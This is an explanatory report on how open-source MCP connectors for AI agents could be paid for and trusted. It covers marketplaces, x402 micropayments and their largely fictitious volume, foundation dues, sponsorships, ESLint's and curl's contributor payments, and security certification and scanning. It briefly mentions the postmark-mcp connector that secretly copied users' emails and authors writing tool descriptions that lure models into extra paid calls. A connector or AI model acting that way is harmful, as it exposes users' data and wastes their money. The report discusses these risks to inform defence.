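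An independent author could try a lower price. Suppose the invoice connector's author charged each firm $12 a year. After a card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the author would receive about $11.35 from each, so payments from 529 of the 3,000 firms would cover $6,000. A firm that gains $50 a year would be $23 better off after paying the fee and spending $15 of staff time on the paperwork. But if the connector's code is free and easy to run, the same firm could install it and pay nothing.

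### Marketplaces that pay authors

A marketplace hosts other people's tools, collects the money and gives the authors a share. Apify, which began with tools for extracting data from websites, keeps 20% of a tool's revenue. Under its pay-per-event plan, it also deducts the cost of running the tool, according to Apify's *Monetize Actors*. A hypothetical tool that charges 1 cent per call and costs 0.2 cents to run would earn its author 0.6 cents per call, or $6,000 a year from a million calls. MCPize, a smaller marketplace with more than 950 connectors, also gives authors 80%, according to the research firm Verdantix.

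Apify's *Build and monetize MCP servers* says that it pays developers more than $500,000 a month and quotes one who makes over $2,000. Both figures come from Apify, which wants more developers to build tools for it. Divided evenly among the 7,000 tools advertised on the same page, the payouts would be about $71 a month per tool. They are probably very uneven, and many of the tools collect data from websites rather than connect agents to business software.

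Authors also compete with the marketplace's owner, Apify. An anonymous analyst at Signal Census counted 25,787 tools in Apify's store in May 2026. Apify had published 110 of them, and those drew 29.5% of monthly users.

The owner can change the terms too. Apify used to let authors rent out tools for a fixed monthly fee. It stopped accepting new rental tools in April 2026 and planned to end rentals on 1 October, when it would move any remaining tools to a plan that charges users only for running costs (Apify). Authors who hadn't switched plans by then would stop earning from those tools. Apify made the change because it wanted clearer prices and expected agents to become buyers, and a monthly rental suits a person better than an agent that needs one result.

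Glama, which runs a catalogue and hosts connectors, predicted that many connectors would be abandoned unless somebody found a way to reward open-source authors. It promised a revenue-sharing plan "soon". It also reported that at least half of the 81 MCP-related websites it followed had closed or changed business, so a host may close while authors still rely on it.

### How an agent pays for a single call

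Card payments don't work for very small purchases. Stripe's standard American fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents, as *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes, so a seller would pay about 30 cents to collect one cent. One solution is to sell calls in bulk. On a $5 purchase of 1,000 calls, the fee is about 45 cents, or 9%.

Another solution is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the designers of the web's main protocol reserved in the 1990s but that hardly anyone used. Payments are usually in USDC, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar, and go through a blockchain, a public record of transfers. A purchase has five steps:

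1. The agent's software requests something from a server, such as a search result.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that controls its money, signs permission to transfer that amount. The software then repeats the request with the permission attached.
4. A payment processor called a facilitator checks the permission, records the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
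5. The server returns the result.

The exchange takes about a second, and the agent doesn't need an account with the seller. Nobody has to approve the purchase, so a faulty agent could keep buying. Amazon Web Services made its own agent payments generally available in August 2026 and now lets customers set limits on spending and time, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

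An author can add similar charges to an MCP server. Stripe's *Monetize your Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes a method that accepts cards as well as digital currency, but calls the method experimental.

### How many calls would cover a year of upkeep

The table shows how many paid calls would bring in $6,000 a year, before hosting costs or fees. Context7 charges half a cent per extra call.

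| Price per call | Calls a year | Calls per user with 3,000 users | Calls per user with 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | 6,000,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| $0.005 | 1,200,000 | 400 | 40,000 |
| $0.01 | 600,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| $0.10 | 60,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

At half a cent per call, a connector with 3,000 users raises $6,000 a year if each user makes about one call a day, which is plausible for a tool that firms use at work. With 30 users, each would have to make about 110 calls a day. A higher price would reduce the number of calls needed, but each of the 30 users would still have to pay $200 a year. Charging per call makes small sums easier to collect but doesn't spread a fixed cost over more people.

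Current prices also depend on a subsidy, because facilitators usually pay the network fee themselves. On Base, the blockchain that Coinbase built, this fee equals about a fifth of a typical payment, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The median payment there was 0.6 cents in August. If facilitators passed on the fee, an author charging that price would need 1.25 million calls instead of a million to earn the same amount.

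### How much of the traffic is genuine

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by September 2026. Adding other blockchains brought the total to 165 million payments worth over $50 million.

But a person can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost, because the facilitator covers the fees. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much money reached an outside seller in 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where the seller's income went, and grouped wallets that appeared to belong together.

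They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because the payer and seller were the same wallet or the money never left a closed group. These payments carried 54% of the value. Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments by paying themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds in November 2025. Another 63.8% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder.

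Only 15% of payments, worth $12.8 million, went to somebody outside the payer's group. The researchers could trace $187,861 of that to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The rest may include payments for private services as well as ordinary transfers. Some payments within groups could also be real purchases, if a company manages wallets for its customers and settles with them elsewhere. Genuine sales could therefore total far more than $187,861, but the blockchain records don't show the true figure or whether a buyer received anything.

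In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs estimated how much payment volume came from AI agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed about half as self-payments or other suspicious patterns. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The test excluded buyers that always paid the same price, so it may have missed agents that use one service repeatedly. For a maintainer, whether the money comes from a real customer matters much more than whether that customer is an agent, because a payment from an ordinary script covers upkeep just as well.

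### What sellers earn

Most sellers earn almost nothing. The 25,163 Base listings in Coinbase's catalogue used only 811 payment addresses, and Ling and colleagues found that 624 of these had received a payment. Those 624 had a median income to date of $3.96, and 97 of them had earned at least $100. If all of the $187,861 had gone to connectors, it would have paid for the upkeep of about 41 of them over those nine months, with nothing left for servers.

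Later figures are similar. Bitquery, using a broader definition of x402, found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers received another payment in August. Many of the rest had probably only tried out the system, because about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still active a month later. But even a regular seller may earn little, since a thousand payments a month at the median price would bring in $6.

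x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 to known sellers on Base over 30 days to mid-October. It had validated 1,521 sellers, so the average was about $22. This is a minimum, since the method could not match every payment to a seller.

These figures cover all kinds of online services, and none of the studies separates out MCP servers. AgentMarketIndex, which lists MCP servers alongside other services, recorded verified earnings as "Unknown" for every service in December 2026 because it had collected no payment receipts. There is no public evidence of how many connectors earn their authors a good living. Some may, especially through subscriptions, which don't appear on a blockchain.

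### Whether charging improves upkeep

Payment per call gives an author a direct reason to make repairs, because income stops when the connector breaks, whereas donations may continue for months. Marketplaces can also do some of the maintenance. Apify says it keeps hosted connectors compatible with new versions of MCP, which could save an author up to 16 of the 60 hours in the earlier example. However, nobody appears to have compared the same connectors before and after they began to charge, and authors who already maintain their tools well may be the most likely to charge.

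An author who earns money from every call also has a reason to split one useful action into several paid steps, or to write a description that attracts unnecessary calls, since models choose tools largely by their descriptions.

The evidence on whether users leave for free tools is weak. Signal Census' *$0 Wins* found that free tools in its sample of Apify's store averaged 233 users a month, compared with 168 for tools that charge per event. But one free tool made by Apify, with 21,797 users, probably accounts for almost half of the free group's total. Without Apify's five most popular tools, the averages would be about 121 for free tools and 140 for paid ones. Paid tools may also do more valuable jobs, so neither comparison shows what would happen if a free tool started to charge.

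Whether a connector's author can charge users probably depends on what those users can copy. Context7's connector code is open source, but copying it doesn't provide the documentation that Upstash collects and keeps up to date. A connector that only passes invoices to an accounting service has no such content. Its users can run the free code themselves or have an AI agent write a substitute, so the author can charge only for the convenience of hosting.

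## Sponsorship, pledges and foundation grants

A maintainer who cannot charge users may still find a company or foundation willing to pay. Large sums usually go to foundations, whose boards decide how to spend them. Smaller sums go to maintainers, often through GitHub Sponsors or Open Collective, which collect donations for open-source projects. Either way, someone has to choose the recipients, which is hard when few people have heard of a tool.

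### What companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, is the foundation closest to connectors. The Stack reported when the foundation launched that Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each paid $350,000 for platinum membership. Platinum membership is limited to eight companies, so no others can join at that level. The foundation's price list sets gold membership at $200,000 and silver at $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the company's number of employees. Companies that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Approved universities, nonprofits and government bodies can join for free but can't vote.

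Membership announcements suggest that the Agentic AI Foundation now has roughly 50 gold members, assuming none has left. It had 18 at its launch and announced another 18 in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Four more had joined by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and another three by August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). In October it added seven, including the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

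At list prices, the eight platinum and 50 gold members would pay $12.8 million a year. The announcements also add up to about 195 silver members, who would pay another $1 million if each paid the lowest rate. The silver members' actual total is probably higher, because they include companies as large as Dell and SoftBank.

If the foundation shared the $12.8 million equally among the 49,562 records in the official registry in October, each would get about $258, or 4% of the hypothetical upkeep cost of $6,000 a year. The registry has grown much faster than the dues. In August, when dues from the platinum members and 43 gold members came to $11.4 million, each of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census would have got about $527.

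The foundation does not share its dues among servers. They fund the protocol and the foundation's other projects, its events and its staff.

### Who spends the dues and who benefits

Each platinum member has a seat on the governing board, which sets the budget. Gold members share one seat and elect someone to fill it. In January 2026 this was Zhong Wu of the online shopping company Shopify, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley, who testified to the Senate about Log4j as president of the Apache Software Foundation, now works at Amazon Web Services and chairs the AAIF's board. A technical committee with one person from each platinum member reviews projects that apply to join. The eight largest payers together have most of the control over the AAIF, though the Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer it.

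A connector's author could ask the foundation to host the project. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* asks for good adoption, a strong community of contributors, clear governance, a plan for the next six to twelve months and the potential to grow beyond one company or one group of maintainers. An invoice connector with 30 users and one author would not meet most of these criteria. The foundation has since added a "sandbox" phase for early-stage projects, but the projects it has accepted since its launch include agentgateway, A2A and Agent Router, which are shared infrastructure for directing agents' traffic or letting agents communicate, rather than connectors to a particular service.

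The foundation supports its hosted projects more with services than with cash. It offers them GitHub's and Cloudflare's business features, credits for automated testing, an AI coding assistant for maintainers and publicity at its events. These save projects money, but they don't pay anyone for maintenance work such as repairing a connector.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) website has pages for its staff, events, ambassadors, awards and working groups, but lists no budget or grants programme. The charter of LF Edge (2021), a fund of the same type within the Linux Foundation, allows it to raise and spend money to support its own technical projects, including their infrastructure. If the AAIF has similar rules, it could make grants, but they would go first to projects it hosts.

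The foundation also gives awards. Gilbert explains in *Announcing the winners of the first AAIF Annual Technical Excellence Awards* that a volunteer committee, drawn partly from the foundation's board and technical council, chose the first winners in October. The award for technical work goes to people who contributed to an AAIF project, so someone who wrote only a connector would not qualify.

Spending on the protocol may still help little-known connectors more than dividing the money among them would. Suppose better SDKs and clearer migration guides saved each connector's author one hour a year. At $100 an hour, the time saved across the 49,562 servers would be worth almost $5 million a year, and the foundation would not have to find or vet any authors. Only connectors that still have a maintainer would benefit.

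### The $12.5 million for security

In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF, two security programmes at the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). Since Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company, the money came from five corporate groups, all of them also platinum members of the AAIF. Amazon gave $2.5 million of the total.

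The donors want to help maintainers deal with the growing number of AI-generated security reports. Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money and work with the projects they choose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, welcomed the programme but warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. Maintainers also need people and tools to sort through the reports.

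Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of nearly $300,000. Its recipients include package registries and foundations as well as individual projects. Large grants are cheaper to administer relative to their size. If assessing an applicant took ten hours at $100 an hour, the $1,000 cost would be about 0.3% of a $300,000 grant but 17% of a $6,000 one. A funder that paid for small connectors one at a time would spend a much larger share of its budget choosing them.

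Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser hopes to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 200,000 projects, the $12.5 million would come to $62.50 each, so most could benefit only from shared tools. A scanner that also writes and tests fixes might be worth more than $62.50 to a connector's author who has time to review them.

Grants to registries can also help obscure software. Mark Ryland, a security director at Amazon Web Services, credits Alpha-Omega with helping the Rust Foundation introduce trusted publishing, which protects against stolen keys. Once a registry offers trusted publishing, even the author of a package with ten users can adopt it.

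### Microsoft's and OpenAI's sponsorships

In October 2025 Microsoft and GitHub sponsored nine open-source MCP projects. The projects, listed in Microsoft's *9 open-source projects the GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code teams*, include Context7, the documentation connector from Upstash, and tools that let agents edit code, build games in Unity or run programs in isolation. At least two came from individual programmers, Anthony Fu and Peter Steinberger, so corporate sponsorship sometimes reaches people working on their own. Microsoft did not say how much each project received.

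According to the announcement, the projects were chosen "based on community engagement" and to support tools that developers use. Most of the nine help people write software, which also makes Microsoft's coding products more useful. A company has good reason to spend its money this way, but projects chosen by community engagement will seldom include a connector for accountants or hospital staff, even a popular one, because its users may never visit GitHub.

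It also tends to favour tools that have other sources of income, such as Context7, which already sells subscriptions. One of the nine projects is a testing tool from MCPJam, which joined the AAIF as a silver member in 2026 and so pays dues.

OpenAI gave $160,000 in sponsorships in June 2026. That would have been enough to cover 26 connectors for a year at $6,000 each.

### The Open Source Pledge

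The Open Source Pledge, an initiative of the software company Sentry, asks companies to pay $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Companies had paid $7.2 million by October 2026, Vlad Miricioiu told RedMonk. That equals one year's pledge for 3,600 developers.

Each company chooses the maintainers or foundations it considers important and pays them directly, without the money passing through the organisers. Projects don't need a minimum number of users or a committee's approval, which makes this the most open of the large schemes to little-known tools. A company that depends on an obscure invoice connector could cover the connector's whole $6,000 upkeep with the amount it pledges for three developers, but it could also give everything to one famous foundation.

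Many companies don't know whom to pay. Miricioiu found gaps in their dependency graphs (maps of which packages rely on which), and it was often unclear whether a project still had a maintainer. A company could unknowingly depend on software that nobody had supported for years.

Better data would help only partly. Andrew Nesbitt, who works with Miricioiu at the Software Stewardship Lab, built a public index of 14.4 million packages and 24.6 billion dependency relationships. It can show who depends on a package when a developer has declared the dependency publicly. But companies' own code is mostly private, and connectors are usually listed in an AI application's settings, not among a program's dependencies. A remote connector may appear in those settings only as a web address. A company could therefore scan all its code and pay the maintainers of every dependency it found, but still miss a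 connector that its accounts department uses every day.

Companies that keep a private registry of approved connectors have a better list. The registry records which connectors employees may use, and the company's systems may record how often employees use each one. The Open Source Pledge allows a company to send part of its money to the authors on that list. The harder cases are companies where employees install connectors without telling anyone.

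Paying an individual maintainer can take more work than choosing whom to pay. Google's *Community feedback* (2026) describes a public meeting that year where maintainers and Google staff discussed how hard it is for a company to pay people in many countries when it has no contract with them. GitHub Sponsors and Open Collective handle some of the paperwork, but neither can guarantee continued funding. Some companies find it easier to buy a support contract or pay for a trip to a conference.

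Miricioiu told RedMonk that American charities have found it hard to convince the IRS that writing and maintaining open-source software is a charitable activity. He thinks this is one reason foundations have often paid for other things.

### How the choice of rule affects an obscure tool

Funders use four main rules to choose recipients, often in combination. The table shows how each would treat a connector with 30 users.

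| Rule | Example | Information the funder needs | Chance for a connector with 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee choice | AAIF hosting, Alpha-Omega grants | An application or a personal recommendation | Low, unless a committee member knows the field |
| Popularity | Microsoft's nine projects | Stars, downloads or online discussion | Almost none |
| Dependency graph | Companies that scan their code for the Open Source Pledge | Complete lists of the packages in use | Low for the connector, better for the packages inside it |
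| Security criticality | Security grants | How likely a failure is and how much harm it would do | Good if the funder counts harm per user, poor if it mainly counts users |

Popularity and dependency graphs are easy to apply because a computer can do most of the work, but both can reward people for the wrong things. Maintainers at Google's meeting warned against paying for numbers that are easy to inflate, such as the count of code changes. They suggested paying for a written report of what a maintainer has done and plans to do, though a person would have to read it.

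ESLint, a free program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, began giving part of its sponsorship income to the packages it depends on (ESLint, 2020). Sharing income this way can get money to less famous projects. ESLint's developers knew which packages they depended on, so they didn't need an outside scan. The maintainers of a large connector could do the same for the packages inside it, if they had income to share.

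Security criticality can favour an obscure tool over a popular one. Take two invented connectors, each with a 2% chance a year of a serious failure. One gives 30 companies access to their payroll, and a failure would cost each of them $50,000. The other lets 3,000 companies read public documentation, and a failure would cost each of them $50. The expected yearly loss is

chance of failure × number of users × loss per user,

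which comes to $30,000 for the payroll connector and $3,000 for the documentation one. Maintaining the first for $6,000 is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the expected loss. Maintaining the second would cost more than the entire loss it could prevent, although it has a hundred times as many users.

A funder would need to know what each connector can reach and who uses it. An examiner can find out what a connector can reach by reading its code or the permissions it requests. Publishers rarely know their users, so a funder would have to guess how many people use a connector and how much they could lose. Even a rough guess might be better than ranking connectors by stars, which don't measure harm.

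### ESLint's payments to its team and to outsiders

ESLint is one of the most popular tools in its field, with almost 3 billion downloads in 2025, according to ESLint (2026). It has paid people for more than six years, which is long enough to show what regular funding can do for one project.

In February 2019 ESLint set out to raise $20,000 a month. Nine months later it was receiving just under $10,000 a month, after contributions from nearly 150 companies, projects and individuals (ESLint, 2019). That was enough to hire a longtime maintainer, Kai Cataldo, for 20 hours a week at $5,000 a month. ESLint also paid the members of its technical steering committee up to $1,000 a month each. In its review of the first year, *支付贡献者一年的费用* (2020), the team wrote that committee members had gradually become more active since the payments began, and considered this part of the programme a success. The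 team had no similar project without payments for comparison, and the committee was small, but the team already knew its members' work.

In 2022 ESLint also began to pay contributors outside its team. Its leaders thought it unfair to reward team members for their code and give nothing to others who did similar work. They first set aside $1,000 a month for a contributor pool, and later a tenth of the project's income. Anyone who made a substantial contribution could receive money, including people who answered questions or improved the documentation.

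ESLint's pool paid out $51,180 over four years. Payments fell from $7,900 in 2022 to $4,500 in 2023, then rose to $24,680 in 2025. If the 2025 payments used the pool's full tenth of ESLint's income, that income was about $247,000, or $83 per million downloads. At the same rate, a connector with 1,500 downloads a week would raise $6.50 a year.

Most first-time contributors had never heard of ESLint's contributor pool, so it cannot have been their reason for taking part. But it did encourage people to return, and some later joined the team, according to the project's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026). For a project that needs future maintainers, gaining those few people may have mattered more than the code they first submitted.

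### Why ESLint stopped paying outsiders

On 13 November 2026 ESLint closed the pool. Nicholas Zakas, ESLint's creator, wrote that cost was not the reason. In 2025 the project had begun to receive many code changes and reports made with AI. The team welcomed some of them but decided not to pay for them, because a person could tell an AI tool to fix something without spending time learning how ESLint worked.

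After that decision, the team had to judge whether contributors had used AI. It asked them to disclose this, but some did not, and AI-generated work became harder to recognize as models improved. Other people began searching the project's payment reports for suspected AI users and sending Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. He wrote that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool". By November, most submissions were AI-generated, and the team no longer wanted to spend time investigating them.

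ESLint could have paid for useful changes regardless of how people made them. This would have ended the investigations, but it would also have rewarded anyone who could produce many acceptable changes with little effort, and the team would still have had to review each one. ESLint intended the pool to attract people who might stay. Zakas leaves open whether contributors who rely on AI will become as committed to the project as earlier contributors.

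In April 2019, the team behind the file transfer program curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. The programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid more than $100,000 for them, according to Chiang (2026) in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, a column on how projects now limit outside contributions. In the early years more than 15% of reports were valid, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%, or fewer than one in 20. The team ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the financial incentive to invent reports.

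Invented reports almost stopped that spring, but AI tools were also improving quickly and there were changes at other projects too, so it is unclear how much ending the bounty helped. Curl did not have the same trouble with proposed code changes. About 200 automated checks run on each one, and maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes them all.

Both projects had paid strangers for something that AI made easy to produce. Chiang argues that projects are now short of people to review the work, and that they should recognise reviewing, testing and clear descriptions of problems as contributions. A funder could follow this advice by paying a known maintainer for time instead of strangers for each submission. ESLint's closure applied only to outsiders, and its donation page has advertised $80 an hour for its senior team members. At that rate, the 60 hours a year in the invented connector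 example would cost $4,800.

Paying only people a project already knows gives newcomers no income while they learn, so a project with one tired maintainer may find it harder to attract a second. Connectors with a single author are most likely to have this problem, and the author may have no colleague to help judge whether a stranger is trustworthy.

### Evidence on security grants

The largest set of published results comes from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund. Each project selected for its spring 2026 session would receive $10,000, an AI coding assistant, three weeks of security training and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service. The $10,000 alone would cover 20 months of upkeep for the invented connector, so even one grant could make a real difference to a small tool.

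GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports on 138 projects with more than 200 maintainers. The participants published 191 entries in the public database of software flaws, prevented more than 250 passwords or keys from leaking, and dealt with over 600 that had already leaked. That averages about 1.4 published flaws and four leaked secrets per project.

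These repairs are useful, especially those to leaked secrets, which an attacker can use at once. But the figures do not show how many of the problems the maintainers would have found anyway. Maintainers who apply for three weeks of security training probably care more about security than most, and they received the training, tools and money together, so any of the three might explain the results. A rise in published flaws can also mean better searching and more honest disclosure rather than safer software. GitHub could learn more by choosing at random among equally good applicants and comparing those accepted with those turned away.

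The evidence for Alpha-Omega's grants is also mostly a record of completed work, such as critical repairs in Node.js and the PHP security team's contact with 35 other maintainers. It is hard to show that a grant prevented an attack. The grants do show that money can reliably buy an audit, a temporary post or a new security feature for a registry. One-off grants are poorly suited to keeping a connector compatible with a service that changes every few months, because that work is never finished.

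GitHub also offers free tools to many more people. Over 280,000 maintainers are eligible for tools that include an AI coding assistant and scanners for flaws and leaked passwords. Each additional user costs GitHub little, and no committee has to compare applications. A maintainer of a small connector may qualify, but would not be paid for the time spent using the tools.

### Maintainers who do not want the money

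In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 16% of maintainers were unpaid and did not want payment. For some, a small sum may be more trouble than it is worth. Maintainers at the Google meeting advised others to consult a tax professional before accepting money, because different kinds of funding have different tax consequences. If a consultation cost $200, it would use up most of the $258 equal share of AAIF dues in the earlier illustration.

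Money can also change what users feel entitled to. A hobbyist who publishes a connector can ignore a request for months without breaking a promise, but may feel obliged to answer quickly after accepting a company's sponsorship, even if the agreement doesn't require it. The maintainers who met Google wanted funders to state in advance how much they would give, when they would give it and what they expected. A donation with no duties attached is easier to accept, but it doesn't assure the donor that anyone will repair the connector.

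Instead of paying authors, a funder can sometimes hire a contractor to update several connectors at once and send each author a tested change to approve. Updating 30 connectors after a protocol revision would cost $12,000 if each took four hours at $100 an hour. Each author would still need to review the change, and a tired one might approve it too readily, so the funder would have to choose the contractor carefully. If an author didn't reply, the contractor could publish a fork under another name, but the connector's users would then have to learn that it existed.

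## Certification, scanning and security attestation

Funders and users often can't tell a well-maintained connector from a neglected one. A certificate can help if someone they trust has checked the tool and reports the result honestly. Labels vary greatly in what they cover, and the cheapest ones rely on the word of the tool's author or on software that is often wrong.

### Why good tools go unrewarded

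Suppose half of all hosted invoice connectors are reliable and worth $50 a year to a firm, while the other half are unreliable and worth $10. A firm that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $30. If a reliable connector costs its author $35 a year per customer to run, the author loses money and stops offering it. Only unreliable connectors remain, and firms that realise this will pay no more than $10. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. If a reliable connector is free, its author misses out on users, donations or reputation instead of sales.

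A certificate helps only if good tools are more likely to have it than bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(good | certified) = P(certified | good) × P(good) ÷ P(certified),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose 80% of connectors are good. If half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones are certified, a certified connector has a 95% chance of being good. If half of each group is certified, the chance stays at 80% and the certificate gives users no information. If 30% of good connectors and 60% of bad ones are certified, the chance falls to 67%, and users would do better to choose a connector without a certificate.

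### Four claims that a label can make

A word such as "verified" or "secure" can refer to four different claims.

| Claim | Typical evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known person or company published the tool | Proof of control over an account or web domain | The publisher may be careless or dishonest |
| The package came from a particular source and build process | A signed provenance attestation | The source code may be harmful |
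| The tool passed a test on a certain date | A scan, an audit or a set of protocol tests | The test may miss a flaw, or the tool may change |
| Somebody will maintain the tool | A support contract, a second maintainer or a record of prompt repairs | People and companies can still stop |

The publisher of postmark-mcp, the connector that secretly copied users' emails, could have met the first three claims by proving control of an account, using a trusted build service and passing a security test on each of the first fifteen versions. Those certificates would have been accurate but would not have stopped the sixteenth version from copying the emails.

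### OpenSSF Scorecard and the Best Practices Badge

Scorecard, a free program from the OpenSSF, examines a project's code repository. Among other things, it checks whether the project has known, unfixed vulnerabilities, whether somebody reviews each change, and whether contributors come from at least two organisations. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk ones, 5 for medium-risk ones and 2.5 for low-risk ones.

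The average can mislead, because a company with unfixed vulnerabilities can outscore a careful author who works alone. Excluding one experimental check, the checks' weights add up to 105. The lone author might get zero for code review and for outside contributors and full marks for everything else, which gives 9.0. A company with a zero for unfixed vulnerabilities and full marks elsewhere would get 9.3. OpenSSF warns that the overall score doesn't show which practices a project follows, and that individual checks produce errors. Finished tools that rarely change also do badly. In OpenSSF's sample report, a project with two code changes in 90 days scores 1 out of 10 for maintenance.

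Anyone can run Scorecard on a public GitHub or GitLab repository, so even a connector with no stars can get a score. OpenSSF also scans a million projects every week, but it chooses them by their dependency relationships. Few connectors are likely to qualify, because other packages rarely depend on them.

The Best Practices Badge relies on the author's answers to a questionnaire. OpenSSF's *Best Practices Badge* describes it as free and voluntary self-certification. The first level, "passing", has 67 criteria, and silver and gold have further lists. A newer three-level "baseline" series covers only mandatory security practices. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) explains that the claims are "mostly self-assertions", though software can overrule some false answers. The site also publishes each project's answers, which gives authors a reason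 to be honest, although this works less well for a connector whose answers nobody reads than for Node.js or the Linux kernel.

More than 10,000 projects take part in OpenSSF's badge program, and about 10% of those pursuing the badge reach the passing level. OpenSSF takes this as a sign that the badge is rigorous, but some maintainers may have left the form unfinished. According to BSSw, a site about scientific software, gold requires a "bus factor" of at least two, meaning that at least two people would have to leave before the work stalled. A lone maintainer therefore can't earn gold, however good the code is. The rule is reasonable for a badge about future upkeep, but a user might wrongly conclude that a project without gold has less secure code.

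### What SLSA levels prove

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for building packages. At Level 1, SLSA's *Build* requires only a record of the source and build process, which an attacker could easily forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect later changes to the package. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the project's build instructions. An attacker who has stolen a maintainer's publishing key would then also have to compromise the build service.

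The SLSA specification states that its levels don't cover code quality, the publisher's honesty or a package's dependencies. A Level 3 connector can therefore contain a package with no build record. In its list of threats, the specification also states that SLSA does not protect users when an author sells a popular extension to someone who then adds code to mine cryptocurrency. SLSA gives little help to users of a remote connector, because they never receive a package to check.

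### What the MCP conformance tests check

The MCP project offers free tests of whether a client or server follows the protocol. A developer can start them with one command, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*. Starting with the July 2026 specification, the maintainers have required somebody to write a test for the mandatory parts of any change to the protocol's behaviour before they finalise it. In September, Carleton (2026), a core maintainer who works at Anthropic, presented hosted tests for clients and servers that are already running. These could help with remote connectors, whose code outsiders often can't see.

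The official PHP SDK shows why detailed results are more useful than a single label. In an August 2026 audit, it passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Nearly all the failures involved signing in. The SDK also had no stable release, so it stayed in the lowest tier, "experimental". But someone writing a server in PHP would care mostly about the server tests.

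Conformance tests can't establish that a connector is useful or safe. An invoice connector could format every message correctly and still record the wrong amount, or send a copy of each invoice to a stranger.

### Schemes that certify connectors

Microsoft runs one of the more thorough schemes, for connectors that work with its Copilot assistant. The publisher must verify its business and control the server's address. Software checks the submission, and then reviewers test every tool with credentials that the publisher supplies. The reviewers also try unusual and hostile requests on tools that act on users' data. Independent publishers that don't own the underlying service must find a partner at the company that does, or complete verification, before they can submit a connector. A volunteer who wrote a connector for another company's accounting service might find either step difficult.

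Other schemes are open to more tools but check less or have few participants. CraftedTrust, a commercial service, had indexed 6,975 servers by April 2026, but only two had live attestations. An open standard for certifying the security of MCP servers began in January, and its repository had 68 stars in mid-March, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars don't measure adoption, but there is little sign of wide use. Glama's *Security* describes a directory that grades a connector's licence, quality and maintenance separately. Separate grades avoid a common confusion, because a tool with an excellent licence may have no maintainer.

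The Linux Foundation's MCP Associate certificate is for people, not tools, so a certified developer could still publish an unsafe connector. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes a two-hour multiple-choice exam on how the protocol works and a credential that lasts two years.

### How often a scanner is right

Automated scanning is the cheapest way to examine thousands of obscure tools, but many of its warnings can be wrong. Kraishan's census of the official registry used a scanner to search code for risky patterns. Kraishan then checked 294 of the warnings by hand, 42 of each type, and judged 165 of them correct, a precision of 0.56.

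The table applies the precision for each type of warning to the number of servers flagged in the census.

| Warning | Servers flagged | Precision | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without proper controls | 1,373 | 0.71 | 975 |
| Dependency with no fixed or verified version | 425 | 0.93 | 395 |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 191 | 0.71 | 136 |
| Command injection | 152 | 0.17 | 26 |
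| Excessive permissions | 127 | 0.24 | 30 |
| Poor handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Passes a user's credential to another service | 98 | 0.79 | 77 |

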